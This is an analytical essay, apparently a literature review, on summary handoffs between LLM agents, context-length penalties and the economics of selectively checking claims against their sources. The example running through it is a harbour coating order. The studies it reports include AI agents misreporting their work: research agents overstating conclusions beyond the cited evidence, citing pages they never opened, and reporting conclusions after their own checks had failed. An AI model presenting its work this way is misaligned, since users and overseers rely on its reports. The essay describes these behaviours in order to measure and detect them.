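If the penalty rises in a straight line, g(c) = g₀ + λc, this simplifies to

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

Anchan and Sen illustrate it with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. They set h = 0.02, λ = 0.000005, s = 300 and k = 400. The right-hand side is 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5, so new agents first do better at 22 steps. With their other values, c₀ = 1,000 and g₀ = 0.002, the model gives these success rates.

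| Steps | One agent | A new agent for every step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% |

These values are assumptions chosen to be plausible, not measurements. The crossover is quite sensitive to summary quality, since raising h to 0.05 moves it from 22 steps to 52. Handing off after every step is also wasteful. On a long task, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/λk), which is 4.5 here.

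If accuracy doesn't depend on length, λ is zero and a single agent does at least as well as a chain at every depth, as Tran and Kiela conclude. But even tiny handoff losses ruin a long chain. With a new agent for every step, the chance of success can't exceed e^−(L−1)h, so a million-step task requires the handoff loss h to be around one in a million. Anchan and Sen cite a system by Meyerson and colleagues that solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of that length without an error, passing on the position of every disk at each handoff.

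### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then ran the ledger task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Each ledger starts with a balance of 50,000 and contains 20, 50 or 100 transactions of about 400 tokens. Most steps need only the current balance, but some release a hold or reverse a deposit or withdrawal from three to twelve steps earlier. These transactions give only an identifier, so the agent has to find the amount in its history or notes.

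One system kept a single growing conversation, while the other started a new agent after every five transactions, giving it a note of about 300 tokens from the previous agent. Both systems processed the same 100 ledgers at each length. A run succeeded if every scored transaction was right and every note carried the balance forward unchanged. The scoring leaves out percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong. The table gives success rates, with the model's predictions in brackets, followed by the share of ledgers with the correct final balance.

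| Transactions | One agent, success | New agents, success | One agent, final balance | New agents, final balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% (46%) | 69% (61%) | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 6% (1%) | 24% (27%) | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% (0%) | 11% (7%) | 0% | 10% |

The new agents did better at every length, and all the differences were statistically significant. At 100 transactions the single agent's context was about 40,000 tokens, well within the model's limit. But its failure rate per step rose from 2.7 per cent when the context was below 2,000 tokens to 71 per cent when it was above 36,000.

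The predictions, which came from separate measurements of the attention curve and the handoff tax, are close to the results. But Anchan and Sen chose their method of analysis after all the runs were complete, which makes the match less impressive than it would be for a prediction fixed beforehand. They put the crossover at 10 transactions but ran nothing shorter than 20, so they did not observe it. Their estimate of the handoff tax, 0.036 per note, has a 95 per cent interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so it is not clearly different from zero.

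The result may partly depend on using a small model under tight limits. Anchan and Sen set gpt-oss-20b to low reasoning effort and allowed it 512 tokens per step. The single agent hit that limit in 5.1 per cent of its calls, compared with 0.13 per cent for the new agents. Excluding the affected ledgers did not change the ranking, though it left only 12 pairs at 100 transactions.

In an earlier pilot, the same model solved arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its error rate stayed between 3.5 and 6 per cent, but the share of answers without the required final line rose from zero to 25.5 per cent. Those answers usually still contained the right number, so the measured failure rate depends heavily on whether a missing final line counts as a failure. If coating reports had the same effect as the irrelevant text, the harbour agent might read every figure correctly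 but fail to apply the "salt water" condition in its instructions.

### Why the notes lost so little

The request for the ledger notes listed what each note had to contain: the balance, every open hold, and the identifier and amount of the last twelve transactions. No later transaction could refer to anything else, so a correct note held everything the next agent might need. In Liu's relay, agents were still discovering the rules when they wrote their notes, so they could not tell which observations would matter. That is why access to the record helped so much there, and why the two experiments do not conflict.

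*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* cites a result from communication theory that applies to this difference. Suppose the reports contain the answers to K yes-or-no questions, and the harbour agent will need one of them. If the upstream agent writes its message without knowing which one, the message must grow in proportion to K to be reliable. If the harbour agent can ask, the question takes about log₂ K bits and the answer takes one. For 1,000 possible questions, that is about 11 bits instead of on the order of 1,000. A reference to the reports lets the harbour agent ask its question after it knows about the sea water.

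A designer who knows the task can get much the same benefit by specifying the handoffs in advance. Anchan and Sen cite a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which models answered questions about investors' transactions buried in long price tables. A division of labour designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. Automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points. The expert design barely helped GPT-4o, which went from 22.1 to 22.6, presumably because it could not reliably do even the individual steps.

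A required field for the type of water would make the coating summaries more like the ledger notes, and the harbour agent would have less reason to open the reports. If nobody thought to require that field, the agent needs to read the reports.

A message can also contain the right information in a form its reader cannot use. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that the receiving agent uses one of two correct replies better than the other, although both determine the right action. The paper therefore values a message by how much it improves the agent's next decision, minus the burden of handling it. By that standard, a short sentence about sea water may be worth more than the table it came from.

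### Four designs for the harbour agent

Suppose the harbour agent makes 20 calls to its model while it compares products, checks stock and places the order. Whatever the agent reads at the start stays in its context, so the model processes that text 20 times. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that the provider charges full price for the first reading and a tenth of that for each later one.

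| What the agent reads | Tokens per call | Tokens over 20 calls | Full-price equivalent with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 300-token summaries | 3,000 | 60,000 | 8,700 |
| Summaries and a 150-token quotation for each | 4,500 | 90,000 | 13,050 |
| Summaries and two opened 2,000-token passages | 7,000 | 140,000 | 20,300 |
| All ten reports | 300,000 | 6,000,000 | 870,000 |

Relying on the summaries alone leads to the wrong order. Adding quotations uses 1,500 tokens and prevents this error if the quotation from the leading report includes the fresh-water condition. A 150-token quotation has room for the whole sentence and some of the surrounding text.

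With 4,000 tokens of opened passages, the agent can read the results section for its leading candidate and then for the next one. It finds the condition even if the upstream agent would never have quoted it, but it knows the other eight products only from their summaries. If both candidates lack sea-water tests, it has to open more passages. It could open 148 such passages before its context reached the size of the ten reports.

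The full reports contain every condition, including one in an appendix. But they may not fit in the model's context window, and even if they do, the model may miss the sentence that matters. An intermediate option is to open the full report on only the leading candidate, for a total of 33,000 tokens, about a ninth of the length of all the full reports. This would still include a condition in that report's methods section.

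Anchan and Sen's illustrative slope gives a rough idea of when extra text is worth including. At λ = 0.000005, 4,000 more tokens add 0.02 to the penalty at each step that includes them, or about two percentage points of failure. Opening two passages of that combined length is therefore worthwhile for a single step only if it prevents a wrong order more than about 2% of the time, and it must do so more often if the passages stay in context for 20 steps. A twenty-token quotation adds only 0.0001 per step, so almost any useful condition justifies it. The slope for a current leading model could be much lower. The median fall of 10.4 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens is about 0.1 points per thousand tokens, a fifth of the illustrative figure. Extending either slope to 300,000 tokens would be guesswork.

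### Prices, caching and rereading

Prices vary by model and change often, but they scale the cost of all four designs equally. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million input tokens, the 20 calls would cost 6 cents with summaries alone, 14 cents with two opened passages and 6 dollars with all the reports. Small models can be far cheaper. Anchan and Sen paid about ten dollars for 309 million prompt tokens and the model's output, or roughly three cents per million prompt tokens. At that rate, even the full reports would cost about 19 cents, and accuracy would be a stronger reason than cost to leave them out.

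Prompt caching makes rereading cheaper. The provider stores the processed form of the text at the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later call begins with exactly the same text. With the discount assumed above, the full reports would cost 87 cents instead of 6 dollars. If text near the beginning changes, the model must process everything after it again, so an agent should put the stable summaries first and add opened passages at the end. Stored text also expires, so an order that waits overnight for approval may be charged at full price again. Caching doesn't improve accuracy, because the model still has all 300,000 tokens in its context.

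The table leaves out the tokens used to write the summaries. Ten upstream agents summarising one report each would process at least 300,000 tokens in total. If the harbour agent could decide in a single call, giving it the reports would use no more tokens than summarising them. Over 20 calls without caching, summarising first takes about 360,000 tokens in total, while giving the agent the full reports each time takes 6 million. Summaries save even more when several agents use them.

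In a single growing conversation, the total number of tokens processed rises roughly with the square of the number of steps. On ledgers of 100 transactions, Anchan and Sen's single agent processed 2.0 million prompt tokens, while the new agents processed 0.2 million. Both systems generated about 10,000 tokens, so almost all of the saving came from less rereading. On the shortest ledgers, the new agents generated twice as many tokens as the single agent because they also wrote notes.

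A longer handoff can still lower the total if it saves enough steps, as the raw trace did for two of the three successors in *Handoff Debt*. Similarly, the harbour agent might read one 2,000-token section instead of running several searches that each return a fragment. After using the section, the agent can remove it from its context and keep only a short note with the locator.

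## Choosing which claims to check

The ten coating summaries might contain a hundred claims. Opening a 2,000-token passage for each would put 200,000 tokens back into the harbour agent's context, which is most of what the summaries saved. With selective verification, the agent checks only the claims where an error would do the most harm against their sources.

### Load-bearing claims

A claim is load-bearing if the decision or the main conclusion would change if the claim were false. To identify these claims, the agent supposes that each one is false and works out whether its plan would change. If the leading coating cut corrosion by 10 per cent instead of 40, the agent would order a different product, so the 40 per cent figure is load-bearing. The laboratory's location is not load-bearing, because the agent would place the same order if the laboratory were in Hamburg instead of Rotterdam.

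The supposed error has to be realistic. A true figure of 39 per cent would also make the claim false, but the agent would still order the coating if the next best achieved 25 per cent.

The claims most worth checking are those that could change the agent's decision, and these are not necessarily the most prominent, the most uncertain or the easiest to check. A summary may open by calling a coating the best-selling product in its class. The agent may doubt this, and one search might settle it, but the search is wasted if the agent would buy the coating anyway. The last line of the summary may mention that the manufacturer has never recalled the product. That claim may sound certain and take an hour to check, but a recall could change the decision to buy. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) has a formal version of this point, in which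 finding out whether a tool has degraded has no value if the same action is best either way.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) use a similar test to decide which claims in long research reports experts should check, because checking a single claim can take hours. They grade each claim from 1 to 5 by how removing it would affect the report. Removing a grade 5 claim breaks the report's main argument, while removing a grade 1 claim improves the report. In their example, 40 per cent of the checks go to grade 5 and none to grade 1. Within each grade, they favour claims that an automatic checker could not support.

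However, a removal test can underrate claims that something bad has not happened, because removing a claim is not quite the same as supposing it false. The agent would not order the coating if it learned the line about recalls was false, but it would probably still order it if the line were removed, because it would have no reason to think of recalls.

Importance also depends on the question. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label the claims in an answer as vital, okay or less important to the user's question. GPT-4o labelled about 4 of 22 claims as vital for questions with a single answer, and about 11 of 29 for open-ended questions. The harbour agent will likewise get a shorter list if it asks which claims determine this order than if it asks which are important in general.

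### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a claim misstates its source, and L the loss that the agent averts if it notices in time. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. A check costs c and notices a misstatement with probability d, so an expected loss of p(1 − d)L remains. It also raises a false alarm on a correct claim with probability f. Each false alarm costs D, for example because the order waits a day while someone rereads the report. The expected cost with the check is therefore

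c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fD

The agent should check when this is less than pL, which simplifies to

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·D

The left side is the loss the check is expected to prevent. The right side is the resources the check uses plus the expected loss from a false alarm. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) credits Howard (1966) and DeGroot (1970) with this way of valuing information before acquiring it.

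Suppose p = 0.05, d = 0.8, c = 1 dollar, f = 0.1 and D = 500 dollars. The right side is then 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 500 = 48.50 dollars, and the break-even loss is 48.50 / (0.05 × 0.8), or about 1,213 dollars. If a wrong corrosion figure would lead to a loss of 100,000 dollars, the left side is 0.05 × 0.8 × 100,000 = 4,000 dollars, so the agent should check the figure. If an error in the price of a sample tin would cost 20 dollars, the left side is 80 cents, so the agent should use the price without checking it.

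Almost all of the 48.50 dollars comes from false alarms. Without them, it would be worth checking any claim with more than 25 dollars at stake. With these values, only about 30 per cent of alarms are real, because correct claims are much more common than misstatements. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools that check citations, similarly concludes that language models are worth using as checkers mainly where errors are common, or where a person filters out the false alarms afterwards.

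The rule assumes that the agent goes ahead if it does not check. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds the option of not acting. Suppose that postponing the order costs 2,000 dollars and a wrong order costs 100,000. With p = 0.05, ordering unchecked has an expected cost of 5,000 dollars, so an agent that cannot check should postpone. A perfect check would let it order in the 95 per cent of cases where the claim is right, which saves 1,900 dollars on average compared with always postponing. Under the simple rule, the same check would be valued at 4,900 dollars, because the comparison is with ordering unchecked.

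The saving is largest, at 1,960 dollars, when p = 0.02 and the agent has no preference between ordering and postponing. *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (2025) likewise finds that a check has the most diagnostic value near the point where the decision would switch.

An agent can also use a cheap check to decide whether to pay for a better one. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), the best policy has two thresholds. The agent accepts claims that score high on the cheap check, rejects those that score low, and sends the rest to the expensive check. Suppose an engineer charges 50 dollars to read the coating report, and rejecting a correct claim costs 500 dollars. The agent should accept the corrosion figure without the engineer only if the cheap check leaves it more than 99.95 per cent sure the figure is correct, since a 0.05 per cent chance of losing 100,000 dollars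 has an expected cost of 50 dollars, the same as the fee. It should reject the figure without the engineer if it is less than 10 per cent sure. Paying the engineer to check the sample tin's price is never worthwhile, because accepting a wrong price costs only 20 dollars.

### Where the inputs come from

The losses L and D depend on the decision. For the harbour, L might be the cost of stripping and recoating the structure, and D the cost of a late start. The term c covers the tokens and any human time a check uses. Anchan and Sen count a checker's tokens and the agent's own work at a handoff against the same budget, so c should also include the value of the work the agent could have done with those tokens.

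The chance of a misstatement, p, can be estimated from past comparisons of summaries with their sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven research agents on four sets of questions. Depending on the agent and the questions, between 22 and 93 per cent of the main conclusions were materially stronger or broader than the cited documents warranted. A language model judged the conclusions, and a human annotator agreed with only 62 per cent of the problems it flagged, so the true rates may be lower. p is probably also lower for a figure copied from one report than for a conclusion drawn from twenty. A single value of p for every agent and kind of claim would therefore be badly wrong for some of them.

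To estimate d and f, a developer can hide claims with known answers among the claims sent to the checker. Huang and colleagues did this with a quarter of the claims they gave to experts, and the experts judged only 60.8 per cent of those correctly. To apply the rule, the developer has to count missed errors and false alarms separately, because they have different consequences and an overall accuracy figure combines them.

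Errors in these estimates move the break-even loss by very different amounts. Each row below changes one value from the example.

| Change | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| None | $1,213 |
| p = 0.01 instead of 0.05 | $6,313 |
| p = 0.2 instead of 0.05 | $256 |
| d = 0.4 instead of 0.8 | $2,425 |
| f = 0.01 instead of 0.1 | $144 |
| D = $5,000 instead of $500 | $11,900 |
| c = $10 instead of $1 | $1,438 |

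A tenfold error in the price of the check hardly matters, but a tenfold error in the false-alarm rate or the cost of a false alarm changes the threshold by a factor of eight to ten. The decision about both example claims is the same in every row. Checking the 100,000-dollar claim is worthwhile unless p is below about 0.06 per cent, and checking the 20-dollar claim is worthwhile only if p is above 77 per cent. Rough estimates are good enough for claims like these, but the agent needs better ones for a claim with 2,000 dollars at stake.

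Models don't seem to make this calculation reliably without help. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave seven models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a partner before relying on it. Testing was the better choice in 42 and skipping it in 32. In one scenario, a test that cost 0.30 reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, and six of the seven models bought it. Many of the tests the models chose had no expected value.

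### Shared and alternative supports

L also depends on how many decisions rely on a claim. Suppose the agent uses one figure for the harbour's salinity to choose the coating, its thickness and the inspection interval, and a wrong figure would cost 600 dollars on each. Together the losses come to 1,800 dollars, which is above the 1,213-dollar threshold, and one check covers all three. An agent that considered each decision separately would never check the salinity, because each loss alone is below the threshold.

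Testing claims one at a time can miss a risk when a conclusion has two independent supports. Suppose either a laboratory result or a record from another harbour would be enough to justify the order. If the agent supposes only one of these claims false, the other still supports the order, so the order doesn't depend on either claim alone. But if both are false, the agent loses 100,000 dollars. It should therefore also test the two claims together, by supposing both false.

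The rule then suggests checking one of them. With p = 0.05 for each claim, an error in the laboratory result matters only in the 5 per cent of cases where the harbour record is also wrong. L is therefore 5,000 dollars, enough to justify a check. If the laboratory result passes, the chance that it is still wrong falls to about 1.2 per cent. L for the harbour record is then 1,156 dollars, just below the threshold, so the agent can stop.

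This depends on the supports being independent. If the harbour record repeats a figure from the laboratory report, one mistake affects both, and L is close to the full 100,000 dollars. An agent can detect this dependence only if it knows where each claim came from. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which language models reconstruct the checkable claims from another agent's work record and track the evidence for each.

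### PRIME

The system that Khosravi and Huo (2026) describe in *PRIME* takes a set of possible conclusions, from weak to strong, and a limit on the number of tool calls. Before anyone looks at the evidence, it decides which alternative combinations of checks would justify each conclusion. Khosravi and Huo call each combination an evidence route.

For the harbour, the strongest conclusion might be "suitable for permanent immersion in sea water". One route to it could require a completed sea-water test and confirmation that the formula has not changed since. Another could require a marine certificate and an inspection record from a comparable site. If the agent finds that the sea-water test is unfinished, PRIME directs it to the certificate, provided enough calls remain to complete the second route. A separate program records every result and reports "suitable" only once one route is complete.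 The 40 per cent figure does not count towards either route, even if the agent quotes it accurately.

Khosravi and Huo tested this on 480 tasks built from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company filings, mainly with Qwen2.5-32B. An agent that could see the routes and its own results still reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7 per cent of tasks. In 67 cases, it had already recorded a failed check on every route to the conclusion it reported. With PRIME, the rate was zero, but this follows from the design of the test, because the same routes were used for scoring.

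In the planning results, refusing unjustified conclusions made agents stop early with weak conclusions, and they scored an average of 30.1 out of 100. Telling them which checks remained raised the average to 45.5, and having the program run those checks itself raised it to 59.2, the highest possible score on these tasks.

Letting an agent direct the search helped less consistently. In a version where each piece of evidence could be in any of three places, PRIME scored 51.5 on the smallest workable budget, compared with 40.3 for checking in a fixed order. With twice the budget, PRIME fell behind, scoring 48.8 to the fixed order's 58.5, again because the agent stopped early.

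PRIME's method of choosing also differs from the checking rule. It pursues the strongest conclusion still within reach by the route with the fewest remaining checks, regardless of how likely each check is to fail. In one of the paper's examples, it uses all three of its allowed calls on the strongest conclusion, but the last check fails. That leaves no calls for a weaker conclusion that two calls would have justified.

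### Knowing when to stop

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) stops searching when every claim required for an answer has evidence. A small model first reads the question and lists those claims. After each search, another small model matches the new sentences against the list.

On three sets of questions that require combining several facts, an agent with 3 billion parameters usually kept searching until it reached its limit. The stopping rule cut its searches by 17, 18 and 2 per cent without a meaningful loss of accuracy. With ideal lists taken from the datasets' own annotations, it cut them by 37, 45 and 20 per cent. Much of the possible reduction therefore depends on the quality of the list. The method took less time but used more tokens in total, because the checking model also has to read the text.

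A larger agent, with 7 billion parameters, had the opposite problem. It stopped before it had evidence for every item on the ideal list on 51 to 79 per cent of questions. With the generated lists, making it continue in such cases raised accuracy across all questions by about 3 to 7 percentage points. Roh and Han did not test larger models, which may stop at better times.

*HESP* (Zhuowen Liu and Zhixuan Wang, 2026) separates choosing what to check from deciding when to stop. Its system, which investigates security alerts, ranks possible checks by how much they should reduce uncertainty. This ranking raised the rate of verified completion by 26 to 35 percentage points for every model that reached conclusions by itself. Llama-3.1-8B never reached a conclusion by itself, but a stopping rule outside the model raised its rate from zero to 91.7 per cent.

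### Checking at the end of a task

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compared different times to check a coding agent's work on 500 software repairs. The system checks actions rather than claims. At selected steps, the agent proposes several actions, such as edits or commands, and a model chooses one before any of them runs. The table shows cost relative to the agent without checks.

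| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Closing steps only | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking the closing steps succeeded on eight more tasks out of 500 than checking at fixed intervals, with about a fifth as many checks. But each method ran only once, and three runs without checks varied by about as much. The reduction in checks is therefore better established than the higher success rate.

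Zou and colleagues then trained a small model to decide when to check. Averaged over repeated runs, it solved 77.2 per cent of tasks at 1.09 times the original cost while checking 3.4 per cent of steps. Checking more often could lower the success rate. On a harder subset, one version of the trained model solved 72.3 per cent of tasks when it checked fewer than 1 per cent of steps, 67.2 per cent when it checked every step, and 68.5 per cent with no checks. Some of this drop could come from checks that replaced a good action with a worse one, a kind of false alarm covered by the fD term in the checking rule.

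Another reason to check claims late is that the agent has to know the decision before it can tell which claims the decision depends on. The harbour agent should check claims after it has chosen a leading candidate and before it places an order it cannot cancel.

### The claims a summary leaves out

If the harbour agent lists the claims in its summaries and checks the ones its decision depends on, it will open the coating report and find that corrosion did fall by 40 per cent. But the unfinished sea-water test won't be on its list, because the summary omitted it, so the agent could check every listed claim perfectly and still order the wrong coating.

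Wanner and colleagues' experiment shows how serious this is. They took answers to single-answer questions and either deleted the most important fact or replaced it with a false one. They then looked for errors in two ways. The first checks the answer's vital claims against the sources and flags the answer if any claim is unsupported. The second checks the answer against a list of vital facts from source documents and flags it if any fact is missing. The table shows the percentage of answers flagged.

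| Where the list comes from | Original answer | Key fact deleted | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Source documents | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

The list from the answer was good at finding false facts but useless for finding deleted ones, since it flagged slightly fewer answers after the deletion than before. The list from the documents flagged about 14 percentage points more answers after the deletion, but it also flagged more than half of the original answers. Some of those may have had real gaps, but so many flags would create a lot of work under the checking rule.

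Singha Roy and colleagues make the same objection to checking citations, because every document a claim cites can support it even when the claim omits conditions that limit it. The checking rule can account for such omissions only if it gives them their own probabilities of occurring and of being detected. Suppose a claim that a decision depends on has a one-in-ten chance of lacking a condition that would change the decision. With $100,000 at stake, that adds an expected loss of $10,000, and a check that only compares the claim with its source prevents none of it.

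The simplest remedy is for the agent to read the passage around each claim its conclusions depend on. For the 40 per cent figure, that passage includes the words "in fresh water". As with longer quotations, this fails if the condition is elsewhere in the report. It also fails if the agent reads the passage only to check whether corrosion fell by 40 per cent.

Asking about missing conditions addresses that second failure. Before opening anything, the harbour agent can ask what must be true for the order to be right. One obvious answer is that the coating works in salt water. The agent can work this out from the decision itself, even though the summary never mentions water. Roh and Han's lists and PRIME's routes also avoid relying on the summary, because they start from a question or a set of requirements.

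Singha Roy and colleagues tested reading and asking separately, but in agents that write reports, not agents that check them. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had written research reports from web searches. Luna had opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited, and Sonnet only 2 per cent. The researchers had both models write the reports again with the full text of the cited pages, with instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or with both. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that were materially overstated.

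| What the writer had | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29.4 | 60.9 |
| Web search and instructions | 25.7 | 44.2 |
| Full documents | 23.4 | 50.7 |
| Full documents and instructions | 12.1 | 25.1 |

The two changes had much more effect together than either had alone. An agent needs both the text that contains the condition and a reason to look for that condition.

The team tested this more directly with its scoring method. For each claim, one agent collected supporting passages from the cited documents and another looked for anything that limited or contradicted the claim. The report writers then revised their work using only these passages. Their scores on an expert-written checklist rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points, compared with 4.1 and 9.7 when they received the full documents. The passages contained between a tenth and a fifth as many tokens as the full documents, but finding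 them took considerable computation because the two agents had to search every cited document for every claim.

Asking questions reveals only the conditions that someone thinks to ask about, and PRIME has the same weakness. When Khosravi and Huo had a language model turn a US regulation on reporting clinical trials into evidence routes, the routes left out the deadline extensions that certain certifications allow. Every check ran as planned, but the process still produced 70 unsupported conclusions, 55 of which involved such a certification.

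Random audits can reveal omissions that nobody thought to ask about. An auditor picks a summary at random, reads the whole report behind it, and looks for anything missing that would have changed the decision. Checking random claims from the summary would not work, because it has the same limit as checking the claims the decision depends on: both cover only what the summary includes. Reading one 30,000-token report costs about 3 cents at a dollar per million tokens, plus the auditor's time.

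An audit is unlikely to save the harbour order, because an auditor who reads one of the ten reports has only a one in ten chance of picking the right one. Audits are more useful for measuring how often summaries leave out something important. If 60 random audits find no such omission, the rate is probably below 5 per cent, since at that rate 60 clean audits would occur less than one time in twenty. Audits also test the agent's choice of load-bearing claims, because an agent that never checks the claims it considers unimportant will not discover that it has misjudged one.

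The auditor also has to know what the summary was used for. Someone who reads the coating report without knowing about the harbour may notice that the summary omits "in fresh water" and judge the omission harmless, as the upstream agent did.

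## Checking a claim against its source

Suppose the harbour agent decides to check the 40 per cent figure. A program splits the summary into separate claims, adds any context a claim needs to make sense on its own, and fetches the passage at each claim's locator. If the claim states an exact value, the program compares it with the value in the source. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model reads it alongside the passage.

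The check should return one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecided. The coating report supports "corrosion fell by 40 per cent in fresh water" and contradicts "the sea-water test is complete". It leaves "the coating works in sea water" undecided because it contains no sea-water result. The agent should correct a contradicted claim. If a claim is undecided, the agent should look for another source or postpone the order.

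### How splitting can remove a condition

Short claims are easier to judge than a paragraph in which some statements are right and others wrong. But splitting can itself cause the coating error. Suppose a more careful upstream agent had written, "In fresh-water tests, the coating cut corrosion by 40 per cent and did not blister." A program might turn this into three claims:

- The laboratory tested the coating in fresh water.
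- The coating cut corrosion by 40 per cent.
- The coating did not blister.

The report supports all three claims, but the one about corrosion no longer mentions fresh water. If the harbour agent receives only that claim, marked as verified, it is worse off than with the unchecked sentence. The splitter should repeat the condition in every claim to which it applies, and the handoff should include the original sentence.

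*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for AI-written research reports that restores some of this context. GPT-5-mini splits the text, replaces pronouns with the names they stand for, and records where each claim came from. Writers often cite a source once and rely on it for several sentences, and only 62.5 per cent of the claims that needed outside evidence had their own citation. For the rest, the model identifies the earlier sentence the claim depends on, and the program copies that sentence's citations. Han and colleagues estimate that this raises the share of claims they can check to about 91 per cent.

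GPT-5-mini found 90.7 per cent of the claims human annotators had listed. That figure does not measure how often it kept the conditions attached to those claims, because the model that graded the matches checked only whether the core information was present. "The coating cut corrosion by 40 per cent" might well have counted as a match for the full claim about fresh water.

### Comparing exact values by program

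A program can check names and numbers as well as exact quotations. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) built such a checker for structured data. In this system, an optimiser calculates which credit cards suit a household, and a language model explains the choice. The model must declare each claim's evidence, the names and numbers in it, and its type, such as a comparison of two cards.

The program then checks that the evidence exists, that the names are on a permitted list, that the numbers appear in the optimiser's output, and that the evidence is the right kind for that type of claim. If a claim fails, the program sends the model the reason and gives it one chance to repair the claim. The table shows results for models that had the optimiser's full output.

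| Model | Claims passing, before and after repair | Passing claims per explanation, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% / 28.0% | 1.60 / 1.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.1% / 41.3% | 4.29 / 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% / 54.3% | 7.15 / 6.67 |

A true claim can still fail the check by citing the wrong kind of evidence, so these pass rates do not measure how often the explanations were false. After repair, at least 97 per cent of each model's failing claims cited the wrong kind of evidence. Repair also left Llama and Sonnet with fewer passing claims per explanation, so a higher pass rate did not mean that the reader learned more.

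Three people judged 25 of the claims against the same evidence. The program had rejected four claims that all three people accepted, mainly because the model had written 2400.0 where the optimiser had 2400.00. A coating checker would have the same trouble with "40%", "40 per cent" and "0.40" unless it first converted them to one format.

The raters also unanimously rejected one claim the program had passed. The model had declared no names or numbers for that claim, so the program had nothing to test. Similarly, an upstream agent might write "cuts corrosion by 40 per cent, even in sea water" and declare only the number. The program would then confirm the number without checking "even in sea water".

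Gupta's list of permitted numbers covers the optimiser's whole output. If a coating checker used one list for all ten reports, "40 per cent" would pass even if the agent had attached it to the wrong product. Comparing the claim with the value at a specific locator catches that mistake.

### Judging whether a passage supports a claim

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, combine the program's comparison with a model's judgement. Their system, Sauron, decides whether an agent's finished work meets a list of criteria, such as whether the total in a saved report matches the account data. One model, the investigator, searches the files and the agent's work record. It submits each finding as an evidence atom,

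a = (x, t, ℓ)

where x is the claim, t the type of evidence and ℓ the locator. For the coating, x could be "corrosion fell by 40 per cent in fresh water", t "value in a document" and ℓ "coating-07, version 1, section 4.2".

A program fetches the content at ℓ and rejects the atom if it cannot retrieve anything. The program itself tests exact claims, such as a stored value or the order of two events. Other claims go to a faithfulness checker, a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited content. The checker is instructed to accept a claim only if the content fully supports it and the claim adds no facts and overstates nothing. The investigator gets rejected atoms back with a reason and can revise them. It can use only atoms that have passed to support its verdict on a criterion.

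A checker with these instructions has a good chance of objecting that the result covers only fresh water if it receives the bare claim "cuts corrosion by 40 per cent" and all of section 4.2. A locator for the entire report would work less well, because Sauron shortens long content to 12,000 characters taken from the beginning and end. A 30,000-token report has about 120,000 characters, so the checker would see roughly a tenth of it, and section 4.2 might be missing.

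How a checker defines "supported" matters as much as which passage it reads. In an example from Han and colleagues, the claim that certain solar cells achieve efficiencies above 45 per cent "in lab settings" is judged "supported" because the source reports 46.2 per cent under concentrated light. The claim omits the concentrated-light condition, just as the coating summary omits the fresh-water condition. By this standard, a checker could read the coating report's full sentence and still approve the 40 per cent figure without its condition.

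Neither system's checker separates claims the source contradicts from claims it leaves undecided. In *DEER*, "not supported" covers both a source that disagrees with the claim and one that does not mention the subject. Sauron's faithfulness checker also answers only yes or no, though its one-sentence reason may show which problem it found. The medical-billing system of Hölter and colleagues does make the distinction, which would help distinguish an unfinished test from a failed one in the harbour order.

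### What Sauron's checks add

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 tasks done by a personal-assistant agent, using 2,586 criteria that people had already judged. They report F1, which combines the share of a checker's alarms that are correct with the share of real failures it finds. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron scored 0.96 and cost $298 for the full set. Gandalf, the strongest existing system they tested, scored 0.92 and cost $388. Sauron also scored highest with each of the seven other models they tried.

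Gandalf did not have the agent's work record in that comparison, so part of Sauron's lead comes from access to evidence. In a further test, Gandalf had the complete record. The team planted faults, such as a claim about an action the agent never took, in 637 task records and paired each with a clean version. Sauron detected 97 per cent of the faults and raised false alarms on 2 per cent of the clean versions, while Gandalf detected 74 per cent and raised false alarms on 7 per cent. Accuracy therefore depends on how a system uses the source as well as on whether it has access to it.

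The team then removed or replaced parts of Sauron on a set of 860 decisions, where the full system scored 0.96.

| Change to Sauron | Change in F1 | Cost relative to full system |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator cannot search the work record | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Whole work record in the investigator's context | +0.01 | 3.03 |
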